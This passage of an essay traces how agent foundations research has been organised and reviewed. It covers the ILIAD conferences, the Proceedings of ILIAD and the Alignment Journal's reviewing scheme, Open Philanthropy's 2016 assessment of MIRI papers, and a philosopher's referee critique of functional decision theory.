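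Agent foundations was only one of five tracks at ILIAD. Timaeus and Simplex study what happens when neural networks learn, and their research can succeed without settling what an agent should do when it plays against a copy of itself. The name "agent foundations" also became less common. Iliad calls itself an umbrella organisation for "applied math for AI alignment", which is close to one of the alternative names that Gietelink Oldenziel had listed in 2023. He later described Timaeus and Simplex as two "fundamental science" approaches, the first based on Watanabe's mathematics and the second on Crutchfield's.

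The main disagreement is about whether these theories can answer the original questions. In a discussion after Wentworth's postmortem, one theorist argued that they describe minds at the wrong level. Someone who wants to understand arithmetic could study a calculator's transistors, which in a sense leave nothing out, but would do much better to study numbers. Similarly, a theory of how a network's parameters change may never explain what it is for the network to want something.

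A researcher on the other side replied that to explain why children look like a mixture of their parents, biologists needed to know about genes as well as facial features. The researcher also worried that an AI system that understood its own low-level workings better than people did could exploit them in ways nobody would predict. The critic answered that people couldn't stop such a system even if they understood those workings, but that if they understood its goals, they might be able to build one whose goals didn't include exploiting them.

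Each side has identified something the other's theory leaves out, and neither can yet show that its own is sufficient. The argument is still a reason not to treat the new tracks as a substitute for the old one. If the critic is right, progress in singular learning theory will not show how an agent should reason about its own choices, and someone will have to work on that separately.

Wentworth was happy with the broader group. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he wanted physicists who entered alignment to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they would encourage each other to work on the hard problems. He thought ILIAD had already begun to build such a community and that more dedicated venues would speed this up.

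A later reviewer noted that people at ILIAD were split over the postmortem. An organiser was glad that Wentworth admired the conference but did not want it to become one side in a "culture war". He thought theory was neglected and might prove crucial, but that it would eventually have to succeed through contact with ordinary experimental work. He added that blanket dismissals of that work would make theory harder to defend. A colleague replied that experimental research was valuable too, but that an additional researcher would now do more good in theory, where far fewer people worked. Another reviewer questioned whether everyone should aim directly at one great problem, because researchers with good taste can do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity.

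Theorists also had to consider whether their results would be used and whether they would come in time. At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind discussed how to make theory more useful to experimental researchers. In 2026 Gietelink Oldenziel thought it plausible that AI developers were on track to reach superintelligence by Christmas if they kept racing. If he was right, any theory that needed ten years to mature would come much too late, and this would affect the older problems most.

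### A hundred people for five days

A single ILIAD conference was about as large as ten MIRI workshops. Its hundred participants worked for five days, a total of 500 person-days. MIRI's longest workshop, in April 2013, totaled about 160 person-days, but four of its participants had 22 days together, while nobody at ILIAD had more than a week.

Half-hour conversations with every other participant would take four and a half hours at a workshop of ten, but almost 50 hours at a conference of 100. Participants at larger events therefore have to choose whom to meet, and a newcomer may not know whom to look for. The unconference format helps a little, because a few people can propose a session on one problem and continue it the next day. They can also leave a session when a more interesting one starts.

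The reflection principle of 2012 took four people more than a week of failed attempts, and it probably could not have been found at such a conference. Conferences are better suited to discovering that someone in another subject already has the right tool. At ILIAD, computational mechanics researchers could show agent foundations researchers a method that a small group of logicians might never have found. Anyone who wanted to use it would need months of work after the conference.

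ILIAD was also open to more people than MIRI's workshops, but the main difference was the number of places. In 2024 ILIAD planned for at least 100 people in one week, while MIRI's first seven workshops had brought in 34 guests over a year and a half. MIRI had accepted applications from strangers too, and ILIAD still had to turn many people away.

An organisation can meet many more potential recruits at ILIAD than MIRI could at a workshop, but will spend much less time with each. Most of them also left without the offer of a salary to continue the work, which several of MIRI's guests had eventually received.

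## Review by peers: from forum votes to a journal

Participants at ILIAD could question a speaker for an hour, but few had time to check a long proof. Journals ask referees to do this before publishing a paper. Referees look for errors and press authors to write clearly and compare their results with earlier work. Their approval also shows employers, funders and researchers in other fields that competent people have read the paper closely. Agent foundations researchers had no journal of their own, so they tried several other ways to get errors found, papers improved and sound work recognized.

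### Votes and comments

Pablo (2022), an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, quotes the Alignment Forum founders' hope for "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review" than a journal could offer, and review on the forum did turn out to be faster.

Forum comments catch errors. In 2013 a reader of Yudkowsky's post on the reflection principle noticed that a missing mark had made the main theorem trivial. Readers are good at finding mistakes like this, which one person can spot in a single line and explain in a paragraph. They also choose what to read, so a post may attract someone with the right interests whom an editor would not have thought to ask for a review.

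A forum post with no comments may be correct, wrong or unread. The founders of the Alignment Journal, which opened in 2026, found that a few papers online get close scrutiny while less popular work often gets no thorough expert review.

Comments are less useful for making authors write clearly, because an author can reply in the thread without revising the post. Votes are worst at certifying work, since a score doesn't show whether anyone checked the argument. Universities regard forum review as informal, so an expert who spends a week checking someone's post gets no professional credit for it.

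### Attempts at closer reading

Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano announced the AI Alignment Prize in November 2017. The first round drew more than 40 entries, and six winners shared $15,000. Interest then fell, and the prize ended after its fourth round, which closed at the end of 2018. It gave the judges a reason to read work by little-known authors. Winners could mention the prize in a grant application, but a prize jury has no duty to help authors fix the entries it rejects.

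Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, started the Alignment Newsletter in April 2018. He summarised recent papers and posts and gave his opinion of each separately, so readers could tell the author's claims from Shah's views. The newsletter ran to more than 170 issues and stopped in 2022 after a short revival. One reader later suggested that a part-time employee could produce something similar. Another replied that this takes rare skills, because it is hard to summarise a paper well and even harder to offer an opinion worth reading.

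In 2021 Adam Shimi, who had received an LTFF grant for a year of independent research, tried with Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret to review forum posts as thoroughly as a referee would. They asked readers to suggest posts, discussed their choices and published long reviews, including one of a research agenda by Demski. They also wanted to find out whether any alignment researcher could give useful feedback on any other's work. They reviewed only a handful of posts, and the project never became a regular service. Such a review takes several people many hours, and they had no editor to find the next reviewer.

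The LessWrong Review has lasted longest. Every year since 2019, users have nominated posts from the previous year, reviewed them and voted on which were best. The delay helps because by then people know which ideas they have kept using. But the review covers everything on LessWrong, so a post on decision theory competes with essays on many other subjects. Reviewers also tend to describe how a post affected them. The grateful nominations of "Embedded Agents", for example, are good evidence that the post was clear, but they do not test its claims.

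### The *Proceedings of ILIAD*

The organisers of the first ILIAD conference went further and published refereed papers. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) explain that they wanted to connect the Alignment Forum with universities. Some academics thought alignment researchers were sloppy, ignored earlier literature and often reinvented known results, while some alignment researchers thought academics were slow, too impressed by credentials and unwilling to face the hard problems. Gietelink Oldenziel and Jess Riedel, a physicist, saw substantial truth in many of these complaints.

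Several people warned the organisers of the *Proceedings* that a journal would be an enormous amount of work. They went ahead and released nine workshop papers in April 2025. Their main worry had been getting too few submissions, but they received enough and thought the overall quality was good. The first issue took about eight months, though, and they concluded that it should have taken no more than two. They had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. It was also hard to apply a consistent standard. None of the organisers had made the *Proceedings* their main job, and they found it a heavy burden.

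They changed the procedure for the second issue, which accompanied the ODYSSEY conference of August 2025. Suppose that Ana had turned her variant of the five-and-ten problem into a paper. Under the plan, it would have gone through these stages:

1. Ana submits the paper as a PDF, in whatever layout she likes. She may already have posted it on the Alignment Forum and may publish it elsewhere later, but she can't have it under review at another journal at the same time.
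2. The editor posts the manuscript publicly and looks for reviewers who know the subject. Anyone else can send in a review, and the editor uses it if it is constructive.
3. Each reviewer writes a first report anonymously. Only then can the reviewers see each other's reports and Ana's replies. They continue the discussion with her in private.
4. If the editor accepts the paper, one reviewer writes a second abstract to go beside Ana's. This "reviewer abstract" may borrow from any of the reports, and Ana has to accept it. Any of the reviewers can sign it, or they can all stay anonymous.
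5. The editor decides how useful each review was, and the reviewers are due a payment whether they liked the paper or not.
6. The organisers convert the paper to a web page, which anyone may copy or adapt if they credit Ana. They don't host comments, but she can link to the paper from a forum and discuss it there.

This procedure keeps some advantages of a forum, since Ana's paper is public from the start and any interested stranger can volunteer a review. Private discussion lets reviewers be frank and lets Ana admit a mistake without doing so publicly. But readers never see that discussion, so the organisers relied on the reviewer abstract to summarise its outcome.

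The founders of the Alignment Journal later reported very little conflict between authors and reviewers over the abstracts, though they had expected it. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer follow-up questions after the conference. The founders suspected that paying reviewers for the whole conversation might help, but they couldn't separate the effect of the payments from that of the conference deadline.

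#### A reviewer's abstract

The second issue included Abram Demski's "Communication & Trust", which came out of the research on self-modifying agents that he continued after leaving MIRI. It concerns updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent keeps to the policy it would have chosen in advance. A decision theory looks unsatisfactory if an agent that uses it would rather rewrite itself to use another. But almost any theory fails this test if a problem punishes agents simply for using it, so Demski first had to define a fair problem, which is roughly one that rewards or punishes an agent only for its decisions.

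He then proved that in certain fair problems, an agent using UDT never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided it trusts that it will follow its own advice. His second main result gives conditions under which this trust is justified.

Daniel Herrmann, who had led the agent foundations workshop at the first ILIAD, signed the reviewer abstract. He thought the definition of fairness might be the more important contribution, because people who disagree about decision theories usually judge them by tests that already assume part of the answer. He also warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions, and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic". The framework assumes that copies of an agent can recognise each other and coordinate. It also treats one agent that might see either red or green the same as two agents that each see one colour. This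 suits UDT better than its rivals, which limits the framework's use in choosing between them.

Agent foundations papers most need criticism like Herrmann's last point, because it concerns whether a definition captures the right thing. Readers would not have seen it if the journal had published only its decision to accept the paper, and someone new to the subject would probably not have found it alone. However, the abstract leaves readers to examine the assumptions themselves.

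Two other abstracts are similarly frank. An anonymous reviewer called the main result of John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson's paper on neural networks that behave like random functions a "fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. Rif Saurous noted that Aryeh Brill's model of how general intelligence grows with the size of an AI system involves no learning. The model only calculates the best way to divide a fixed capacity between specialized and general skills. The founders chose these three examples to show what a reviewer abstract can do, so the others may be less informative.

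### The Alignment Journal

Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national science agency, developed the journal from this experiment. Its founders argued in the Alignment Journal's statement of its planned features that every existing venue lacked something alignment researchers needed:

- Traditional journals publish good work in many disciplines, but their editors often don't know the alignment literature, and they are slow and expensive.
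- Machine learning conferences are faster, but favour short-term gains in what AI systems can do. Their reviewers are rushed and come from a limited pool.
- Workshops sometimes support good alignment research, but they filter papers poorly, are expensive to attend and don't give authors a formal publication to help their careers.
- Forums and preprint sites distribute work almost immediately, but close review there is rare and hard for outsiders to recognise.

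The founders chose a journal over a conference so that authors could submit at any time and editors could look for reviewers in neighbouring fields. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers of a conference on AI systems that learn from rewards, made a similar change that October. Its organisers had found that when they assigned all reviewers at once, they chose people more for their availability than their expertise. ILIAD had an extreme form of this problem when it assigned reviewers at random.

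The new journal keeps reviewer abstracts and paid reviews, but its founders planned to pay much more than they had offered for ODYSSEY. They gave this schedule as a possible starting point:

| | ODYSSEY | Alignment Journal, example schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Useful review | $200 | $100, plus $20 a page |
| Excellent review | $400 | Twice the standard amount |
| Early review | No bonus | $100 for each week before a four-week deadline |
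| Reviewer abstract | $100 | $300 |

If Ana's paper is 12 pages long, a standard review would earn $340 and an excellent one $680. A reviewer who finished an excellent review two weeks early and also wrote the abstract would get $1,180. The founders thought an average of about $3,000 a paper would be reasonable, against $850 at ODYSSEY. They compared this with the $50,000 to $200,000 it typically costs to produce a research paper in the United States.

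The founders expected paying reviewers to cause some trouble. A reviewer might disagree with an editor about whether a review was excellent, or suspect that favourable reviews earned more. Editors might overpay their friends. Government employees and foreign students on some visas often can't accept such payments, so the founders planned to let reviewers send the money to a charity instead. They were willing to drop payment altogether if it did more harm than good.

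The Alignment Journal also sets stricter conditions for papers than the *Proceedings*. According to its stated scope, editors ask whether a paper's claims are correct, whether it improves our understanding of intelligent systems, and whether it is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Its main claim should still matter without any particular AI model or dataset. The editors welcome impossibility theorems, refutations and failed attempts at formalisation, provided the author can explain the failure. This should help theorists, who often learn most from discovering why an approach doesn't work and have few places to publish such findings.

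Authors must post a preprint on one of five recognised sites, which do not include the Alignment Forum. They also can't publish the same paper in another journal or conference afterwards, although the editors may accept a substantially extended version of a conference paper. Ana's paper would count as a permanent academic publication, but she would have to take the risk of publishing it in a journal that few people outside the field had heard of.

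#### The opening

Riedel had first hoped to take submissions in April 2026 at the earliest, and eventually to cut the time from submission to publication to about a month. The editors began by inviting selected authors. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit.

That day the Alignment Journal's home page listed four papers under review and none as published. Together they needed nine reviewers and had three. Two of the papers had no reviewers yet, though the editors may have only just started looking. It was too early to tell whether higher pay would bring in reviewers faster.

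One of the four papers addresses a question close to the one Alex Altair's group studied, whether a system that behaves like an agent must contain a model of the world. An earlier theorem showed that one can roughly reconstruct an environment by questioning any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of tasks. The new paper drops that proof's assumptions that the agent never acts at random and can see its whole environment. Another of the four examines when an AI system that pursues an imperfect stand-in for human values would cause a catastrophe.

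### The dispute over philosophy

When the founders announced their plans, one reader argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical. The reader asked whether the journal would accept speculative philosophy that even its author considered unsettled, if it made some progress on what really matters.

Riedel was doubtful. He thought the journal could review a subject well only if it had a good editor for it, and that a new mathematical journal might damage its reputation, "justified or not", by also publishing work judged by less objective standards. Separate sections for mathematics, experiments and philosophy might help, but would be hard to run at first. But he also saw no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that mattered. He suggested that someone who wanted to make the case for philosophy should collect examples of suitable papers. The reader proposed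 Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, but admitted that the more exploratory work they had in mind probably couldn't go in a journal.

The editors were eventually more open to philosophy than this exchange suggested. The subjects they especially welcome include moral philosophy, decision theory and agent foundations, and they accept a conceptual argument if it is "precise enough to be wrong". They reject without review any research agenda or position essay that lacks a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

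This standard suits a paper like Demski's, which turns a vague idea of fairness into a definition that others can criticize. "Embedded Agency" is a less clear case because it has no main theorem, but the editors also accept insightful synthesis and might have accepted it as that. Researchers at an earlier stage, who can't yet say what would prove them wrong, will still need a forum. The journal does not fully provide the venue that Soares wanted in 2018, where researchers could report having become slightly less confused.

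### Automated help

The Alignment Journal's founders also planned to use AI systems at several stages. They let authors and reviewers use AI freely but hold them responsible for any AI mistakes they repeat. They intended to require reviewers to disclose what AI they had used.

Their first priority was finding reviewers, which 75 per cent of editors in an older survey named as the hardest part of their job. Many existing tools match people using publications and citations. If two groups study the same problem under different names and never cite each other, such a tool would miss the connection, but a language model might detect that their ideas are the same. Agent foundations could benefit more than most fields, since its vocabulary comes largely from forum posts that academics rarely cite. A bad suggestion does little harm because an editor can ignore it.

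The founders also wanted AI systems to check papers for errors before editors sent them to reviewers, flagging only problems that an editor could confirm by reading a paragraph or two. Riedel expected editors to reject poor submissions by hand at first. If the tool proved accurate, it might eventually return flawed papers automatically, and authors could resubmit after considering the criticism. Reviewers might also receive an AI report, but only after submitting their own, so that it would not influence their first opinion.

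The best evidence for these plans comes from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, where each of 22,977 submissions received an AI review as well as human reviews. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine measures, with the widest margin for finding technical errors. Their most common written complaint was weak judgement of a paper's novelty and importance. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical.

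This suggests that AI systems could help check the proof in an agent foundations paper but would be less reliable at judging whether the paper's definitions were the right ones to study. The founders seem to have reached a similar view. They were interested in a proposal to let an AI system settle disputes between authors and reviewers, but thought it more promising for questions of fact than of importance.

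### Arguments against a separate journal

An early critic of a separate journal worried that it would further divide the attention of alignment researchers, who already had to follow preprints, company blogs and personal websites. The critic wanted all relevant work to appear on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where donors could pay for good reviews and so turn the forum into a journal. A supporter of a separate journal agreed about attention but guessed that it wouldn't be very hard to start something new. Experience with the first *Proceedings* suggests that this guess was too optimistic.

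The founders planned to keep the journal connected to the forum by announcing submissions there and elsewhere, and by letting any researcher volunteer to review them. When a reader asked for links from the *Proceedings* to public discussions, Riedel thought this might be possible if it were optional for authors. Paying for reviews on the forum would be simpler and might get more posts read, but it would do less for a theorist who wants a university job, because academics would still see a forum post with comments underneath.

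That advantage depends on whether academics respect the journal. The founders admitted that researchers might hesitate to give a good paper to a new publication, and that paying reviewers could look like another way to pocket philanthropic money. They hoped that well-known names and prizes for the best papers would help. The advisory board includes Hutter, Christiano and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, and at least four of the eight senior editors have university posts. The physics journals *Quantum* and *SciPost Physics* show that a new journal can succeed, but *Distill*, a machine learning journal whose web pages the founders admired, had shut down.

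Some academics might also feel that the journal was not meant for them. One reader noticed that the first announcement, which used phrases like "key bets", seemed written for people on LessWrong. Riedel replied that this was just how the founders tended to talk, and promised more conventional language.

Insiders reviewing insiders will be harder to avoid. The journal's fiscal sponsor, Principles of Intelligence, is also the parent organisation of the PIBBSS fellowship and of ILIAD, so a newcomer could train, attend a conference and publish within one charity's projects. One senior editor is Vanessa Kosoy, whose research the LTFF's managers could not assess without references from people close to the field.

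The founders planned for editors to normally invite at most one reviewer suggested by the author, and to look for others in neighbouring disciplines. A member of the advisory board could hear complaints against editors. The founders had not settled a policy on conflicts of interest when they published their first detailed plans. They accepted that volunteer reviewers would differ from a conference's reviewers, but thought this no worse than letting authors suggest reviewers.

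In a small field, the people best able to find a flaw are often the author's colleagues. Herrmann had received LTFF money for a doctorate on embedded agency, the subject that Demski and Garrabrant had named. He could explain the limits of Demski's framework partly because he knew that work well. A philosopher who had never accepted updateless decision theory might instead have asked why anyone should want a decision theory to recommend its own use.

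## What academic reviewers and journals made of the work

Experts from outside the field have sometimes reviewed its research in detail. In 2016 a group of computer scientists assessed several of MIRI's papers for a possible donor, and a philosopher later published much of his referee's report on a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares.

### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Its staff found MIRI's work hard to evaluate because the work did not always fit an academic subject and few people had the background to judge it. Nick Beckstead led the investigation, and Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

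MIRI chose five results that it considered noteworthy from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy asked it to favour newer staff, since their work would show what further hires might contribute. This also reduced the chance of including anything by Paul Christiano, who was one of Open Philanthropy's advisers and had worked with MIRI. MIRI sent:

- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, on a proof-checking system that can reason about its own proofs
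- "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy on what counts as a good estimate when the exact answer takes too long to compute
- "Inductive Coherence", on giving mathematical sentences probabilities that respect the logical relations between them
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", on learning to predict when the correct answers arrive later and later
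- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up

The AI researchers Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei advised Open Philanthropy. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Most papers had two outside reviewers, but the one on reflection had only one because so few people were qualified. No outsider reviewed logical induction because MIRI wanted to keep it confidential at the time. Instead, Dewey and Christiano wrote reviews after hearing a presentation on it.

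#### What the reviewers thought

The paper on reflection did best. Suppose a program should install a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The Löbian obstacle makes it hard for the program to prove this about a successor that uses the same logic. Fallenstein and Kumar used a series of logics, each of which assumes the existence of a greater number of enormous infinite sets than the one below. A program at level 3 can accept proofs at level 2, and one at level 2 can accept proofs at level 1. The program can therefore update itself as many times as its designers allowed for at the start.

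The outside reviewer quoted in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) knew of no earlier system that could do this to any chosen depth in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer found the paper exceptionally well written and guessed that about 20 people had the background to begin such a project immediately. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on any self-updating software, and had apparently not yet built the proof checker that such software would need. One of the advisers thought this was the most impressive MIRI work they had seen, but felt "really unexcited" about it as safety research. The adviser expected future AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb, and thought there were easier ways around the obstacle.

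Reviewers found "Inductive Coherence" clear enough but questioned its purpose. The paper defines a desirable property for a method that keeps improving its probabilities as it computes for longer, and gives an algorithm that has it. One outside reviewer saw no reason to think this was the right property to want. The algorithm was extremely slow, because its running time grows doubly exponentially. If stage n takes 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, stage 5 takes about 4 billion steps and stage 6 about 18 billion billion. Anyone who had to stop early would not know whether the current probability was close to the final one. The same reviewer worked on a related subject and was enthusiastic about the general area, but thought MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities".

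"Asymptotic Convergence" had the worst reception. It is about a learner that follows the advice of several experts and finds out only later which of them was right. If the answer to question n takes about eⁿ rounds to arrive, the learner will have seen only about 14 answers after a million rounds, too few to tell which expert is best. The paper therefore assumes that one expert makes the best possible predictions from the available information, and proves that the learner will eventually match that expert.

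An outside reviewer found several gaps in the proof of a lemma on which the main result depended. At one point the proof took an inequality that holds for a fixed number and applied it to a random one. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. The reviewer also thought it was close to self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when studying how to reason without enough of it.

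The two outside reviewers of this paper disagreed about how hard the result was. One thought an expert could reproduce it in a couple of weeks and write a correct proof in a month or two. The other thought any competent graduate student could derive it in a day or two. Both were unimpressed, but the gap between their estimates shows how imprecise a review by only two readers can be.

#### The verdict and the grant

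Open Philanthropy concluded that the reviewed work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from the reflection paper and Kosoy's draft, which received very mixed reviews. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers stressed the lack of supervision because they expected a supervised student to do substantially better in the same time. MIRI's researchers had colleagues and salaries, but no experienced supervisor to tell them which literature to read first.

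Open Philanthropy also doubted the research's relevance, though more tentatively. Its advisers generally did not think that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

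Open Philanthropy decided against the larger grant and gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. It still funded MIRI because the institute had worked on AI risk when few others did, had helped to explain the alignment problem, and might turn out to be right. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's staff should be compensated for the large amount of time they had spent on the review. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date.

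#### MIRI's reply

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict the results. Soares published his odds for the outside reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016).

| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 10% | 65% | 25% | Impressive |
| Optimal Predictors | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
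| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressive |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 8% | 57% | 35% | Unimpressive, with gaps in the proof |

Soares correctly predicted that most reviewers would not be excited, but he gave the second-lowest odds to the paper they liked best. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if they found serious technical flaws. After the review, Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote "Asymptotic Convergence", wrote clarifications to its proof, and MIRI added them to the online version.

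Soares agreed that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor "Asymptotic Convergence" was compelling alone. The first shows how to assign probabilities that respect logical relations, so that two statements known to exclude each other never have probabilities that add up to more than 1. The second shows how to learn from patterns, such as how often each digit has appeared in π. MIRI was interested because the simplest methods for the two tasks were incompatible, and attempts to combine their advantages had led to logical induction. Reviewers who saw the papers separately and without logical induction could hardly have judged their value together.

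He was less worried about speed. The standard ideal theories of learning cannot be computed, so he regarded a doubly exponential algorithm as progress. He also rejected one reviewer's suggestion that MIRI had overlooked a simple standard method, which gives more weight to experts who have done well so far. The paper included an example in which that method fails. One coin toss decides the answer to every question in a long run, and the learner sees none of the answers until the run is over. An expert who always predicts heads then gets credit for hundreds of correct answers after one lucky toss, so the learner follows that expert with great confidence into the next run.

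Yudkowsky had offered a more general defence before the reviews. He expected the ideas that mattered for safe AI to be very simple at heart, so a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." Reviewers can react this way to both good and trivial ideas, so a donor who accepted the argument would still need another way to tell which kind MIRI had produced.

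Some of the later discussion was about what the reviewers should have looked for. One commenter thought MIRI was trying to build a theory and that it was unfair to judge it by how hard its theorems were, and would have been delighted if an unsupervised student had achieved as much. Another replied that the reviewers had asked whether MIRI's definitions captured the problems it cared about, which is the main question about a new theory. The published reviews support this reply. The reviewers of "Inductive Coherence", for instance, spent more space on the choice of definition than on the difficulty of the proofs.

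A harsher critic thought weak research explained the result better than misunderstanding did, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before. The critic would have sent Open Philanthropy the papers most likely to impress academics. Soares replied that MIRI had few to choose from, having released only ten papers directly related to its agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. If the aim had been technical impressiveness, he might have picked Critch's proof that programs with limited time can cooperate and a paper on agents that predict one another. MIRI had offered the paper on prediction, but it did not meet Open Philanthropy's other criteria.

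The five results were therefore not a fair sample of MIRI's best work. But Open Philanthropy wanted to know what additional researchers would achieve, and recent papers by newer staff were a reasonable way to judge that.

How relevant reviewers judged the work to be depended much more on what they expected of AI. Soares traced the disagreement to two questions: how hard it would be to align advanced AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and how far basic research could change the kind of AI that people build first. Nobody could answer either question by reading the papers more carefully. AI has since advanced mainly through deep learning, the case in which the advisers had expected the agenda to help least.

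### Logical induction and the 2017 grant

Open Philanthropy had planned a deeper reassessment after two years, but changed its mind sooner. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the previous rate. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by someone who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation among machine learning researchers. Open Philanthropy had not found anyone of comparable standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

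On balance, the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now thought there was a much stronger case that the research had some real chance of being extremely valuable. Funding a risky project on that basis is sensible, but it gave one anonymous expert a large influence on MIRI's income. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would not usually make such a grant on the strength of one review, and that its earlier reasons for supporting MIRI also counted.

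The second review also shows that the choice of papers had mattered a great deal. In 2016 outside experts read two papers that MIRI regarded mainly as steps towards logical induction. A leading researcher who read the logical induction result itself had a far more favourable opinion.

### A philosopher referees functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory (FDT) for choices in which someone can predict what the agent will do. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the most popular academic theory, an agent should consider what would happen if it took each action. Under FDT, it should consider what would happen if its decision procedure recommended each action, including the effects on anyone who predicts that procedure.

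Suppose a demon offers someone two transparent boxes. The left one contains $1,000. The right one contains $1 million if the demon predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The demon is right 99 per cent of the time, and the person can see that the million is there. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because their contents are already fixed and the left one adds $1,000. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the right box. People who always do this average $990,000, while people who always take both average $11,000.

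The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal. He reports in *On Functional Decision Theory* that their paper had already been through one round of revisions and still had serious problems. He recommended letting them resubmit it after major changes, but the editors rejected it.

Schwarz does not normally publish his referee reports, but he made an exception because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory had not caught on with philosophers. He thought FDT was wrong, but did not treat this as a reason to reject the paper, since the arguments in published papers rarely convince him. He thinks a publishable paper should make a significant point, explain it clearly, relate it correctly to earlier work and support it with coherent arguments. He thought this paper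 made a significant point but did not meet the other three conditions.

#### His objections

Schwarz's main technical worry was that FDT did not give a way to calculate what to do. An agent using FDT has to imagine that a mathematical function has a different output from the one it has. In ordinary mathematics, everything follows from a false assumption. If FDT in fact recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends two would imply that the right-hand box is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares had described this as the main open question for their theory. MIRI's 2014 agenda had included the same problem, and logical induction had not solved it.

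He also disputed their claim that agents who use FDT do better. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 to keep a secret, and exposure would cost the victim $50,000. The blackmailer targets only people he expects to pay, and one in a hundred of his predictions is wrong.

- Someone who would always refuse faces blackmail 1 per cent of the time and then loses $50,000, an average loss of $500.
- Someone who would always pay faces blackmail 99 per cent of the time and loses $1,000 each time, an average loss of $990.

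FDT recommends refusing, because refusers lose less on average. Schwarz thought this was insane advice for someone who has already received the threat, since that person is now choosing between losing $1,000 and losing $50,000. He admitted he could not prove this from premises Yudkowsky and Soares would accept. Which theory performs better depends on whether one only compares choices within a given situation or also counts how often each kind of agent gets into it.

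Yudkowsky and Soares tried to make the comparison precise by limiting it to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in the dilemma. Schwarz thought FDT always came out ahead only if this definition was read in a peculiar way tailored to FDT. Demski later worked on the same difficulty in his paper in the *Proceedings of ILIAD*, and Herrmann raised a similar concern in his review of it, about assumptions that favour one theory.

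Schwarz gave another case in which FDT seems to do badly even over the long run. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT advised against having children, his father would probably not have had any, and the man would not exist. He would rather exist unhappily than not at all, so FDT tells him to have children, although his choice cannot affect what his father did. A man who used CDT would not have children and would be happier.

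Schwarz also criticized the paper's scholarship. It did not mention David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* or Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory", both of which are close to FDT and deal with similar examples. It discussed only one, rather sketchy version of CDT and ignored the detailed versions philosophers had developed. It also assumed that CDT and its main academic rival both clearly fail in certain cases, although their defenders had answered many of these objections in print.

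#### The replies

A reader commented that a blackmailer who never makes mistakes will never threaten someone who uses FDT, so Schwarz had described impossible situations. The reader added that if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, people who use FDT still do better on average. Schwarz replied that he had meant the predictors to be fallible. He agreed that selfish people who use FDT often do better on average, but did not think this was the right test of a decision theory.

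A LessWrong user questioned whether the person in the example is really facing blackmail. The user argued that a blackmailer has to imagine someone receiving the threat in order to predict what they will do. Someone who would refuse should therefore consider that they are probably only the imagined version, and that refusing prevents the real threat. Schwarz answered that he was certain he was real and that no choice of his could make him hypothetical.

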